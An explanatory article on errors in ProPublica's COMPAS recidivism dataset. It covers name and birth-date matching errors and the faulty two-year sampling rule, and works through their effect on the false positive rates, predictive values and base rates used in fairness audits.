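# Data errors in the COMPAS recidivism dataset and their effect on fairness audits

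## How the COMPAS dataset was built and what a fairness audit takes from it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Courts, jails and probation services in the United States use it to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. The tool became widely known in May 2016 through *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the ProPublica reporters Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner into the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and ProPublica released the records behind that conclusion, which are called the COMPAS dataset.

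Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated predictions treat groups equitably, soon adopted the dataset as a test bed. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles published between 2014 and mid-2021 and counted 81 uses of it. Only Adult, an extract from a 1994 US population survey, had more, with 118. The economist Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, remarked that most users had taken the files as they were. The files contain mistakes in names, dates, sampling, scores, group labels and outcomes. How much a mistake affects a fairness finding depends on how the records were assembled and which numbers an audit takes from them.

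### The tool and its scores

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) dates the first version of the tool to 1998. An agency assembles its COMPAS assessment from a menu of scales. Most of these describe needs that a caseworker might address, such as unstable housing, substance abuse or a lack of schooling. The two main risk scales, General Recidivism Risk and Violent Recidivism Risk, are used for prediction. Outsiders have sometimes confused the two kinds of scale. When a January 2018 article in *Science Advances* put the number of inputs to COMPAS at 137, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the great majority of those questions concern needs and are not used in the risk score. The guide gives 25 items for the general recidivism scale. The model that combines them is proprietary.

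COMPAS converts a person's answers and criminal record into a score in three steps. First, a linear equation combines them into a raw score, a continuous number that rises with predicted risk. In Northpointe's composite norm group, a comparison population of 7,381 people drawn from prisons, jails, parole and probation, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87, with a mean of −0.29. The software then ranks the person's raw score against the norm group and reports a decile score from 1 to 10. In the composite group, the fourth decile ends at −0.4, so a raw score of −0.5 becomes a 4 and −0.3 becomes a 5. Finally, COMPAS labels decile scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

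A decile score ranks a person's risk against a norm group and is not a probability. Someone with a 4 is rated riskier than about 30 percent of the norm group and less risky than about 60 percent. Each agency chooses which norm group to use, and the guide warns that the meaning of a score depends on this choice and that a low score does not necessarily mean low risk if the norm group is unusually dangerous.

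Broward County began using COMPAS in May 2008. The fullest account of how the county used it is *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), an evaluation by Florida State University criminologists for the Broward Sheriff's Office. Three divisions of the Sheriff's Office ran the assessment, but only Pretrial Services matters here. Its staff interviewed people in the main jail shortly after arrest, so that a judge could have the scores when deciding on release. An interview took about twenty minutes. Roughly half of the information came from official records and the rest from the person's answers. Unlike some other users of COMPAS, the county did not calibrate the scores separately for men and women.

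The county also used the scores to decide how closely to supervise people. Its protocol used a combined score from the scales for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. People who scored 1 to 5 had to report in person every other month and telephone weekly. Those who scored 6 or 7 had to report monthly and telephone twice a week, and staff recommended electronic monitoring for those who scored 8 or higher. The judge who presided over first appearances started to receive the scores in March 2009, but Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much he relied on them when deciding whether to release someone.

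Many people who passed through Broward's jails never got a score. Pretrial Services had only enough staff for the main jail, but three satellite facilities also booked arrestees. Lockdowns and shift changes reduced the time available for interviews. Staff did not assess people who refused or were too ill, some of the women held elsewhere, people with bonds so low that they would probably soon pay and leave, or people released at booking with a notice to appear in court. If practice was still much the same in 2013, the pretrial scores describe people who stayed in the main jail long enough for an interview, a narrower group than everyone arrested in the county.

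### From 18,610 people to 7,214

ProPublica chose Broward County because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, in a state with strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the Sheriff's Office. Because the county mainly used the tool before trial, the reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people.

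The scores do not show who reoffended, so the reporters linked them to criminal, jail and prison records. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the Broward County Clerk's Office website. The Sheriff's Office supplied jail records from January 2013 to April 2016, and the state's prison records came from the Florida Department of Corrections website. The reporters matched scores to criminal histories by first name, last name and date of birth, and used the Sheriff's Office's classification of race.

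The later analysis depended on two definitions. The first matched each score to a criminal case, since the score file did not always make the link clear. ProPublica accepted a case if its arrest or charge date was within 30 days of the screening date, the day the person took the COMPAS assessment. The second defined recidivism as a new criminal offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime that prompted the score. ProPublica excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, and later charges for crimes that predated the screening. For most of the analysis, the new arrest had to come within two years, the period over which Northpointe said the score was meant to predict recidivism. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* notes that the charges come only from Broward County,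 so offences elsewhere are not counted.

Each requirement removed some records. Barenstein traced how the count fell from 11,757 people to 10,331. ProPublica removed 719 people because it could find no case information for them. It also removed everyone with one of the last 756 identification numbers, for no reason that Barenstein could discover. Some people were in both groups, so the two removals together took out only 1,426.

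ProPublica made its two-year file from 7,214 of the 10,331 defendants, marking each as rearrested or not within two years of screening. Defendants were included if they either had a new arrest within two years or had at least two years of observed time outside jail and prison. Barenstein showed that this rule included too many recidivists. ProPublica used the two-year file for the tables of errors by race that made its story famous, and most later audits start from the same file.

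ProPublica used a smaller sample of 6,172 people for its regressions because it needed to know what each person had been charged with. Responsibly's *Demo*, which reruns ProPublica's analysis in the documentation of a software package for fairness audits, lists the extra conditions. The charge had to fall within the 30-day window, and ordinary traffic offences were excluded. In this sample, ProPublica estimated that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score, after adjusting for prior offences, age, sex, degree of charge and later recidivism.

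ProPublica put all of this online in a repository called *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, which holds the analysis code and a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and scores. ProPublica also exported tables from the database, and Barenstein notes that other researchers mostly work from these exports. According to the datasheet, nobody has updated the repository since 2017, so it still has any errors it had then.

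### The rates in a fairness audit

A fairness audit compares a predictor's error rates or predictive values between groups. It needs only a group, a score and an outcome for each person. ProPublica reduced the score to a yes or no by flagging everyone with a decile score of 5 or more (medium or high) as higher risk. The outcome was already a yes or no. A recorded recidivist is someone the dataset marks as charged with a new offence after screening, regardless of what they actually did.

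Every defendant in the two-year file therefore lands in one of four cells. For the two largest racial groups the counts are these:

| | Black defendants, low | Black defendants, flagged | White defendants, low | White defendants, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded as recidivists | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Recorded recidivists | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

All the rates in the dispute over COMPAS are fractions of these eight numbers. They differ in which people go into the denominator.

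| Rate | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Among people not recorded as recidivists, the share flagged | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | Among recorded recidivists, the share scored low | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people flagged, the share recorded as recidivists | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |
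| Negative predictive value | Among people scored low, the share not recorded as recidivists | 990 / 1,522 = 65.0% | 1,139 / 1,600 = 71.2% |
| Base rate | Among everyone in the group, the share recorded as recidivists | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates, both of which disadvantaged black defendants. Among defendants with no new offence on record, 45 percent of black defendants had been rated higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those with a new offence, COMPAS had rated white defendants low risk far more often than black defendants.

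Northpointe replied later in 2016 that an instrument of this kind should meet a different test. A flag ought to mean the same thing whoever carries it, and by that standard COMPAS did well: 63 percent of flagged black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants went on to a recorded offence. The company preferred to quote the complements, the 37 and 41 percent of flagged people who had none. The name for this standard is predictive parity, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, agreed that COMPAS satisfies it at the cutoffs that anyone would use. So the two sides did not disagree about the counts. They divided the same counts by different totals. (There was a wider quarrel about ProPublica's methods as well.)

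ProPublica chose the cutoff of 5 based on Northpointe's remark that supervision agencies pay more attention to medium and high scores than to low ones, though in Broward a combined score of 5 led only to the lightest supervision. Changing the cutoff does not remove the disparity. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs.

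The pattern also holds in both samples. In the regression sample of 6,172, Responsibly obtained false positive rates of 42.3 and 22.0 percent and positive predictive values of 65.0 and 59.5 percent. The individual rates differ between the samples by up to about two and a half points, but the comparison between groups still holds. Two papers on "the COMPAS data" may therefore report slightly different numbers because they used different samples.

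Chouldechova argues that the false positive rate matters because of what happens to defendants who are flagged as high risk. Suppose a court gives flagged defendants a heavy penalty and everyone else a light one. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalty for black defendants then exceeds that for white defendants by the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's gap of 21.4 percentage points and penalties ten months apart, black defendants in this group would receive about two months more on average. The example is hypothetical, and the argument changes where a high score brings help instead of punishment. Chouldechova also notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which no statistic can settle.

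### Why the rates cannot all be equal

It would be convenient if a better tool could satisfy ProPublica and Northpointe at once. In general none can, and the reason is arithmetic.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. The group contains pN recorded recidivists, of whom the tool flags a share 1 − FNR. It contains (1 − p)N others, of whom the tool flags a share FPR. The number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of rightly flagged people is therefore

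(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)].

The same ratio must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, since PPV is by definition the rightly flagged share of everyone flagged. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

**FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The formula holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's hunch. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

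The recorded base rates, 51.4 percent for black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants, are far enough apart for this to matter in practice. If COMPAS had the same PPV (61 percent) and FNR (37 percent) for each group as it has over all 7,214 defendants, the identity implies that its false positive rate would be 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. If it instead had equal error rates in both groups, again at their overall values, 67 percent of flagged black defendants would be recorded recidivists, compared with 56 percent of flagged white defendants, and the tool would fail Northpointe's test of equal predictive values.

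This exercise also shows that the identity requires some gap but does not fix its size. The actual false positive rates, 44.8 and 23.5 percent, are further apart than the 42 and 26 percent in the example because the actual false negative rates are unequal too. Chouldechova describes the error-rate gaps as a direct consequence of predictive parity under unequal base rates, which correctly explains why a gap exists but explains less about its size.

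In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for probability scores with no cutoff. It concerns three conditions. Calibration within groups requires each score to match the reoffending rate among the people in each group who receive it, so that 60 percent of those scored 0.6 reoffend. Balance for the positive class requires reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same of non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

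A short calculation makes the theorem plausible. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If reoffenders have an average score of y in both groups and non-reoffenders an average score of x, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only where prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal.

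Both results take the base rates as given. In Broward these are recorded rates, which depend on the matching, the 30-day window and the two-year rule described above. If the recorded difference in base rates between the groups is larger than the true one, then using it also overstates how much inequality in the error rates is unavoidable.

### Where an error can enter

Each kind of error in the file changes the eight counts in the table differently, which gives a simple way to sort the errors.

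Wrongly including or excluding people changes the counts in the confusion matrix, but it can affect some measures and not others. If the sample includes too many recidivists, the base rate and the positive predictive value both rise. The false positive rate does not change, because it is calculated only from people without a recorded new offence. The false negative rate changes only if the surplus recidivists have different scores from the other recidivists.

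An error in the score affects this type of audit only if it moves a person between low and flagged. Many wrong scores therefore have no effect. A person who scored 9 but should have scored 7 is flagged either way, whereas a person who scored 4 but should have scored 5 is counted as low instead of flagged. An error of the second kind can change the other four rates but not the base rate, which does not depend on scores.

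If a person's group label is wrong, the audit counts their score and outcome in the wrong group. Random labelling errors mix the two groups and pull their rates towards each other, so the audit understates any disparity between them. In a group of a few dozen people, a handful of wrong labels can move a rate by several percentage points.

An error in the outcome, or label error, moves a person between rows and can change all five rates at once. Any of the 805 flagged black defendants who reoffended without being arrested is counted as a false positive but should be a true positive. Conversely, if a flagged defendant was arrested but had done nothing, the case is recorded as a true positive when it should be a false positive.

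A single clerical error can act in more than one of these ways. A wrong birth date may link a defendant to a stranger's new arrest, which corrupts the recorded outcome, or it may leave the defendant with no matching case, so that the person is dropped from the sample.

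## Misspelled names and wrong birth dates in the matching of records

ProPublica matched scores to criminal histories by name and date of birth, as the Florida State University criminologists had done in their 2010 evaluation. Statisticians call this task record linkage. Its errors are either missed matches, which leave two records of one person unconnected, or false matches, which connect the records of different people.

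Names were well known to be weak identifiers. *Interstate Identification Index Name Check Efficacy* (1999), a National Task Force report to the US Attorney General, compared name checks of FBI criminal records with fingerprint searches. It put the error rate of newer fingerprint systems at a small fraction of one percent. Checks by name, sex, race and date of birth produced significant numbers of both false and missed matches.

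### How one wrong character changes a record

A hypothetical defendant, Maria Lopez, born on 12 March 1985, takes the COMPAS assessment in 2013 and faces a new charge in 2014. If a clerk types "Lopes" in the 2014 case, the matching links her to her earlier case but not the later one, and the dataset lists her as a non-recidivist. If the misspelling is in her score record instead, none of her cases match, and she is probably among the people ProPublica removed because it found no case for them. If her score record gives her birthday as 21 March and another Maria Lopez was born on that day, she is matched to the other woman's criminal history. That could give her an arrest she never had or hide one she did have. False matches can also occur without a typing error when two people share a name and birth date.

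Most errors in a name or birth date produce a combination that belongs to nobody, so exact matching should miss many more true links than it creates false ones. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2020), in *Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?*, tested this on records of 3 million charges in Oregon courts, where an identification number shows which records belong to the same person. When they linked people by exact name and birth date, the rate of false links rounded to zero. Exact matching misses every true pair that contains a discrepancy, so the rate of missed links equalled the share of such pairs, which the researchers set at between 10 and 40 percent. A machine-learning method that tolerated small differences cut the total error by about 60 percent and produced very few false links.

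In the studies that Tahamont and colleagues discuss, as in ProPublica's, a person who does not appear in the later arrest records counts as not arrested. A missed match therefore leaves no missing value for an analyst to notice, and the person's record looks the same as that of someone who was not arrested again.

Other research deals with missed links that remove people from the data. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026) distinguishes the bias that arises because the linked people differ from the full sample and the bias from false links, which pulls an estimated effect towards zero. ProPublica's procedure could produce both. It could also record the wrong outcome for people like the invented Lopez, who stay in the file but whose later case is not linked to them.

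### ProPublica's check of 400 cases

ProPublica knew that wrong names and birth dates had led to incorrect matches. It checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15, a rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 points. If the same rate holds in the two-year file of 7,214 people, about 270 of them have a matching error, with a range of about 140 to 400. The COMPAS datasheet repeats ProPublica's remark about wrongly entered names and dates as the dataset's known error but omits the rate.

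An audit needs to know how many of the errors changed a person's recorded outcome. ProPublica did not report this, or divide the 15 errors behind the 3.75 percent into false and missed matches. Its check could overstate the number of wrong outcomes that come from false matches, because a defendant linked to a stranger's history still has the right outcome if both people were rearrested or if neither was. It could also understate the number that come from missed matches, which are harder for a checker to find because the missing record is filed under a different name or date.

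More seriously for a fairness audit, ProPublica gave no error rates by race or sex, and the sample was too small to provide useful ones. If it had the same racial make-up as the two-year file, it contained about 205 black and 136 white defendants, with perhaps eight errors in one group and five in the other. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' rates would then be about 4 points either way, which is more than the overall error rate. The check could easily have missed a twofold difference in error rates between the groups.

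*Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2021) provides better evidence on groups, using Texas court and prison records that carry fingerprint-based identifiers. In the court data from Harris County, 1.32 million people appeared under 1.72 million combinations of name and birth date. Gross and Mueller-Smith tested a simple rule that accepts a match if two records agree on five of six items: first, middle and last name, and day, month and year of birth.

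| Group | Share of true matches that the rule found | Share of the rule's matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| White | 81% | 96% |
| Black | 80% | 97% |
| Hispanic | 73% | 88% |
| Men | 79% | 92% |
| Women | 68% | 97% |

These figures make everyday matching look worse than it is, because Gross and Mueller-Smith had already removed duplicate records with identical names and dates, which are the easy cases. The figures are more useful for comparing groups. The rule worked almost equally well for black and white people, so there is little reason to expect very different rates of missed matches in ProPublica's main comparison, which is between these two groups. The rule missed many more matches for women, who more often change their last names, and for Hispanic people. If Broward's records are similar, the COMPAS dataset undercounts new charges most for women and Hispanic defendants.

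### The effect on the rates

Suppose that matching errors caused the file to list 3.75 percent of the recidivists in each group as non-recidivists. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use the term "hidden recidivists" for people who reoffend but have no new arrest on record. The term also suits people whose new charge is on record but was not matched to them, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

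The two-year file has 1,901 recorded black recidivists. If they are 96.25 percent of the true number, another 74 are hidden. The same sum gives 38 hidden white recidivists. Suppose also that COMPAS gave hidden recidivists the same mix of scores as recorded ones. It then flagged about 53 of the 74 and 20 of the 38. Moving all of them to the correct row changes the rates as follows:

| Rate | Black, as recorded | Black, corrected | White, as recorded | White, corrected |
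|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 43.7% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 28.0% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 65.4% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 53.4% | 39.4% | 40.9% |

The false positive rates fall by 1.2 points for black defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants, and the gap between them narrows from 21.4 points to 21.0. Predictive values and base rates change more, by about 1.5 to 2.5 points.

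The false positive rates barely move because the recorded rate is a weighted average. Let h be the share of recorded non-recidivists who are really hidden recidivists. Then

recorded FPR = (1 − h) × true FPR + h × (1 − FNR).

For black defendants h is 4.1 percent, and COMPAS flagged recidivists about 28 percentage points more often than true non-recidivists. Multiplying the two gives an error of 1.2 points in the recorded rate. For white defendants h is 2.5 percent. The assumed rate of missed matches is the same for both groups, but black defendants have a higher base rate of recidivism, so a larger share of their recorded non-recidivists are actually recidivists. This makes the error in the recorded rate larger for black defendants, but by less than half a point.

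False matches affect the recidivist row of the table. Suppose that 3.75 percent of true non-recidivists in each group were matched to a stranger's arrest, regardless of their scores. The false positive rates would stay the same, because the scores of the remaining non-recidivists would have the same distribution. But the recorded recidivists would now include people who had no new charge, and these people tend to have lower scores. Removing them would lower the false negative rate from 28.0 to 26.9 percent for black defendants and from 47.7 to 45.9 percent for white defendants, which would narrow the gap by less than a percentage point.

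Matching errors also make the groups look slightly more alike than they are. Tahamont and colleagues showed that when two groups have the same linking error rates, the measured difference in their outcomes equals the true difference multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the false-link and missed-link rates. They derived this for the treatment and control groups of an experiment, but the algebra applies to any two groups. If the two error rates sum to 3.75 percent, the recorded gap of 12.1 points in base rates would correspond to a true gap of 12.5. *No ground truth?*, another paper on linking administrative data, warns that random linking errors weaken estimated effects, but adds that this may not distort the conclusions in reasonably large datasets.

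### How many errors would close the gap

One can also ask how many hidden recidivists it would take to bring the black false positive rate down to the white one. Let x be the number of hidden recidivists among the 805 flagged black defendants with no recorded new offence. The rates are equal when

(805 − x) / (1,795 − x) = 349 / 1,488,

which gives x ≈ 502. More than 60 percent of these supposed false positives would have to be people whose new charge the matching had missed.

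This calculation assumes that COMPAS flagged every hidden black recidivist, that the white rate is correct, and that the file has no other errors. The first assumption keeps the required number as low as possible. Fogliato and colleagues derived the range of true false positive rates possible for a given number of hidden recidivists, and the rate is lowest when COMPAS flagged them all. If it flagged only 72 percent of them, as it did with recorded black recidivists, about 790 would have to be hidden, or 44 percent of all black defendants recorded as non-recidivists. The recidivism rate among black defendants would then be 73 percent instead of 51 percent.

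ProPublica's check suggests about 270 errors across all groups. If every error were a missed charge against a flagged black defendant, the false positive rate for black defendants would be 35 percent. With 400 errors, the upper end of the margin of error, it would be 29 percent, still above the recorded white rate of 23.5 percent.

The check may have overlooked many missed matches, so the true rate could be much higher. But even if the matching had missed 20 percent of recidivists in both groups, roughly the rate for black and white people in the Texas test, the false positive rates would be 35 percent for black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, a gap of 17 points. Random errors in names and birth dates therefore cannot plausibly explain the disparity that ProPublica reported.

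Fogliato and colleagues show that reclassifying hidden recidivists lowers the false positive rate only if the tool flagged them more often than it flagged recorded non-recidivists. If all 74 hidden black recidivists in the earlier example had low scores, reclassifying them would raise the rate to 46.8 percent. People who reoffend without being arrested could far outnumber missed matches, but that problem comes from using arrests to measure offending, not from errors in matching records.

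### When small error rates matter

A few errors can change the results for a small group. If a group has 20 recorded non-recidivists and COMPAS flagged six of them, its false positive rate is 30 percent. Finding a missed charge for one of the six lowers the rate to 26 percent (five of 19).

In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly reversed up to 30 percent of the outcomes in the test data without changing the trained models. They then measured each group's calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. In every task, the smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's. In an income prediction task, reversing 10 percent of the outcomes changed the calibration error by at least 20 percent of its original size.

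Errors in training data had a similar effect, and for small groups even a 5 percent error rate could matter. In an image-recognition test, methods designed to cope with wrong labels kept calibration stable for the majority group when fewer than 25 percent of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority group was still sensitive to even low error rates.

An audit of COMPAS resembles the experiment with errors in the test data, because the tool's scores are fixed. Researchers who train their own models on the two-year file face errors in both the training and test data. "Minority" here means only a group that is small in the data, and black defendants are the largest racial group in the file. The findings of Adebayo and colleagues are therefore more of a warning about the file's smaller racial categories than about the comparison between black and white defendants. The errors in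 the experiments were also purely random, which errors in names may not be.

Low error rates can also mislead when they differ between groups. *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research*, a review of 13 publications, found that missed matches exclude some parts of a population more than others. Unequal errors can hide a disparity or create one. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) showed that a classifier can meet a fairness standard on the recorded outcomes but violate it on the true ones.

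Unequal errors matter most when the reported difference is small, as with the positive predictive values of 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. These values would be equal if only 33 of the 349 flagged white defendants with no recorded offence had in fact reoffended, whereas closing the gap in false positive rates would take 502 hidden recidivists. A missed-match rate of about 6 percent among white recidivists, with none among black recidivists, would account for the whole difference in predictive value. If the 6 percent applied only to black recidivists instead, the true difference would be about 8 points, twice the reported one.

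## The two-year cutoff applied to only some defendants

Matching errors probably affect a few hundred of the 7,214 people in the two-year file. A mistake in the rule for choosing those people had a larger effect. It wrongly included 998 people, about one in seven of the total, all of them recorded as recidivists. Barenstein reported the mistake in 2019, three years after ProPublica released the data.

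### How the rule let in too many recidivists

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016. Anyone screened after 1 April 2014 therefore had less than two years of follow-up, and the records cannot show whether that person went two years without a new arrest. The simplest solution is to leave all such people out. ProPublica believed it had done this, and wrote in its account of the method that it had removed people with less than two years of recidivism information.

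But the rule ProPublica applied, as Barenstein showed, accepted either two years of observed time outside custody or a new arrest within two years. Joining the conditions with "or" caused the error, because only defendants without a new arrest had to meet the two-year observation requirement. Each condition seems sensible by itself. Someone arrested five months after screening, for example, is already known to be a two-year recidivist, without another nineteen months of observation.

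Under ProPublica's rule, defendants with late screening dates entered the file only if they were arrested again. For example, two hypothetical defendants might both have taken the COMPAS assessment on 1 September 2014. If police arrested one again in March 2015 and the other had no new arrest by April 2016, nineteen months after screening, the rule would include only the first.

| | Screening date up to 1 April 2014 | Later screening date | Whole file |
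|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 3,963 | 0 | 3,963 |
| New arrest within two years | 2,253 | 998 | 3,251 |
| Base rate | 36.2% | 100% | 45.1% |

ProPublica thus kept 44 percent more recidivists than it should have, which raised the base rate by 8.8 percentage points. The 3,963 non-recidivists include 220 people whose new arrest came more than two years after screening, outside the study's window. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica had kept the extra recidivists on purpose or through a coding error. ProPublica's separate data on violent reoffending have the same problem.

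Statisticians call this outcome-dependent sampling, because a person's chance of entering the sample depends on the outcome under study. Some researchers do it on purpose. In a case-control study, they recruit patients who have a disease and a comparison group who do not, knowing that they can't use the share of patients in the sample to estimate how common the disease is. Most users of the two-year file did not know that their sample was outcome-dependent.

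### How the screening dates exposed it

Barenstein found the error by plotting how many people took the assessment in each week of 2013 and 2014. The histogram for the full set of 10,331 defendants looks unremarkable apart from an unexplained dip in June and July 2013, which is already in the data Broward County supplied. The bars for the two-year file should stop at 1 April 2014, but they only become much shorter there and continue to the end of December.

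Splitting the histogram by outcome shows that the non-recidivists stop at the cutoff, while the recidivists continue past it in the same pattern as in the full data. The totals also show the error. Between the full data and the two-year file, the number of people with no new arrest at any time falls from 6,858 to 3,743, but the number with a new arrest falls only from 3,473 to 3,471. The two missing recidivists had no valid COMPAS score category.

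The recidivism rate is between 35 and 38 percent in each of the five quarters through March 2014, then jumps to 99 percent in the next quarter and 100 percent in the last two. The rate for the second quarter of 2014 is below 100 percent only because ProPublica kept non-recidivists screened on 1 April itself.

Barenstein checked the result with Kaplan–Meier survival curves, a standard method for including people whose follow-up ends early. For each day on which someone is rearrested, the method divides the number of new arrests, d, by the number of people still under observation, n. The estimated share of people with no new arrest by a given time is the product of all the terms (1 − d/n) up to then. Someone with nineteen months of follow-up counts toward n for nineteen months and then leaves the calculation, so that person can be included without guessing what happened later.

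The curve for the full data shows that 34 percent of people had a new arrest within two years, compared with 37 percent in the corrected two-year file and 46 percent in ProPublica's version. Survival analysis cannot repair ProPublica's version because it is missing people with late screening dates and no new arrest, who should have been counted in n.

The same method could have revealed the problem in 2016. ProPublica's survival models covered more than 10,000 defendants and counted each as at risk until a new offence or the end of the records, so they did not depend on the faulty rule. From these models, ProPublica estimated that 61 percent of men and 48 percent of women with high scores (8 to 10) reoffended within two years. Other researchers soon reported a rate of 75 percent for high-scoring defendants of both sexes combined, in tables drawn from the two-year data. Their sample was somewhat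 different, but combining ProPublica's estimates for men and women would give a rate between 48 and 61 percent.

### Which rates move

To correct the file, Barenstein dropped everyone with a screening date after 1 April 2014, which left 6,216 people, and recalculated ProPublica's tables.

| Rate | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
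| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were correct) | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rate, because it removes only recidivists. It barely changes the false negative rate, because COMPAS flagged 62 percent of the removed recidivists and 63 percent of those who remained.

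The identity that links the rates shows how far the predictive values move with the base rate. Rearranged to put the positive predictive value on the left, it reads

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − FNR) / FPR.

The last fraction is the rate at which COMPAS flags recidivists divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else, and it is 1.94 in both versions of the file. The odds of recidivism, p / (1 − p), fall from 3,251 / 3,963 = 0.82 to 2,253 / 3,963 = 0.57. The right-hand side therefore falls from 1.59 to 1.10, so the positive predictive value is 61 percent before the correction and 52 percent after it. This drop is due to the smaller share of recidivists in the corrected file, since COMPAS separates recidivists from non-recidivists as well as before.

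Applying the cutoff to all defendants changes the error measures that Northpointe preferred. The share of flagged people with no recorded new offence rises from 39 to 48 percent, and the share of low-scoring people with one falls from 31 to 24 percent.

Correcting the file hardly changes the overall accuracy of COMPAS, but it reduces its advantage over a forecast that nobody will reoffend from ten percentage points to two. That forecast is right 55 percent of the time in ProPublica's file and 64 percent of the time in the corrected file. Accuracy at a single score cutoff is a crude measure, however. Barenstein also compared the two files at every possible cutoff, by plotting the share of recidivists that COMPAS flags against the share of non-recidivists that it flags, and the two curves coincided.

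### Black and white defendants

The correction removes 557 black and 322 white defendants. The remaining 3,139 and 2,132 give these rates:

| Rate | Black, ProPublica's file | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica's file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
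| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

ProPublica's main finding holds. The gap in false positive rates is still 21.4 points, and the gap in false negative rates grows slightly, from 19.7 to 20.9 points. ProPublica's regression should hold for a similar reason. It already adjusted for later recidivism, and extra recidivists have little effect on a comparison between people with the same outcome.

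Correcting the data weakens Northpointe's defence, which rests on equal predictive values. In ProPublica's file, these values differ by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.9 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. In the corrected file, the difference is 6.0 points, with a margin of 4.4, which is hard to attribute to chance. In that file, 51 percent of flagged white defendants have no recorded new offence, compared with 45 percent of flagged black defendants.

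Northpointe also argued that COMPAS was equally accurate for black and white defendants. Barenstein lists accuracy among the results that stay similar, and it changes only a little within each group. But it falls for black defendants and rises for white defendants, so the difference between them roughly doubles, from 3.2 to 6.5 points. For white defendants, COMPAS at this cutoff is now slightly less accurate than predicting that nobody reoffends, which would be right 69.8 percent of the time.

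Base rates show a similar pattern. The difference between black and white defendants is about the same in percentage points, 12.1 in ProPublica's file and 12.6 in the corrected file, but ProPublica's rule understated the relative difference. The black base rate is 31 percent higher than the white one in ProPublica's file and 42 percent higher in the corrected file.

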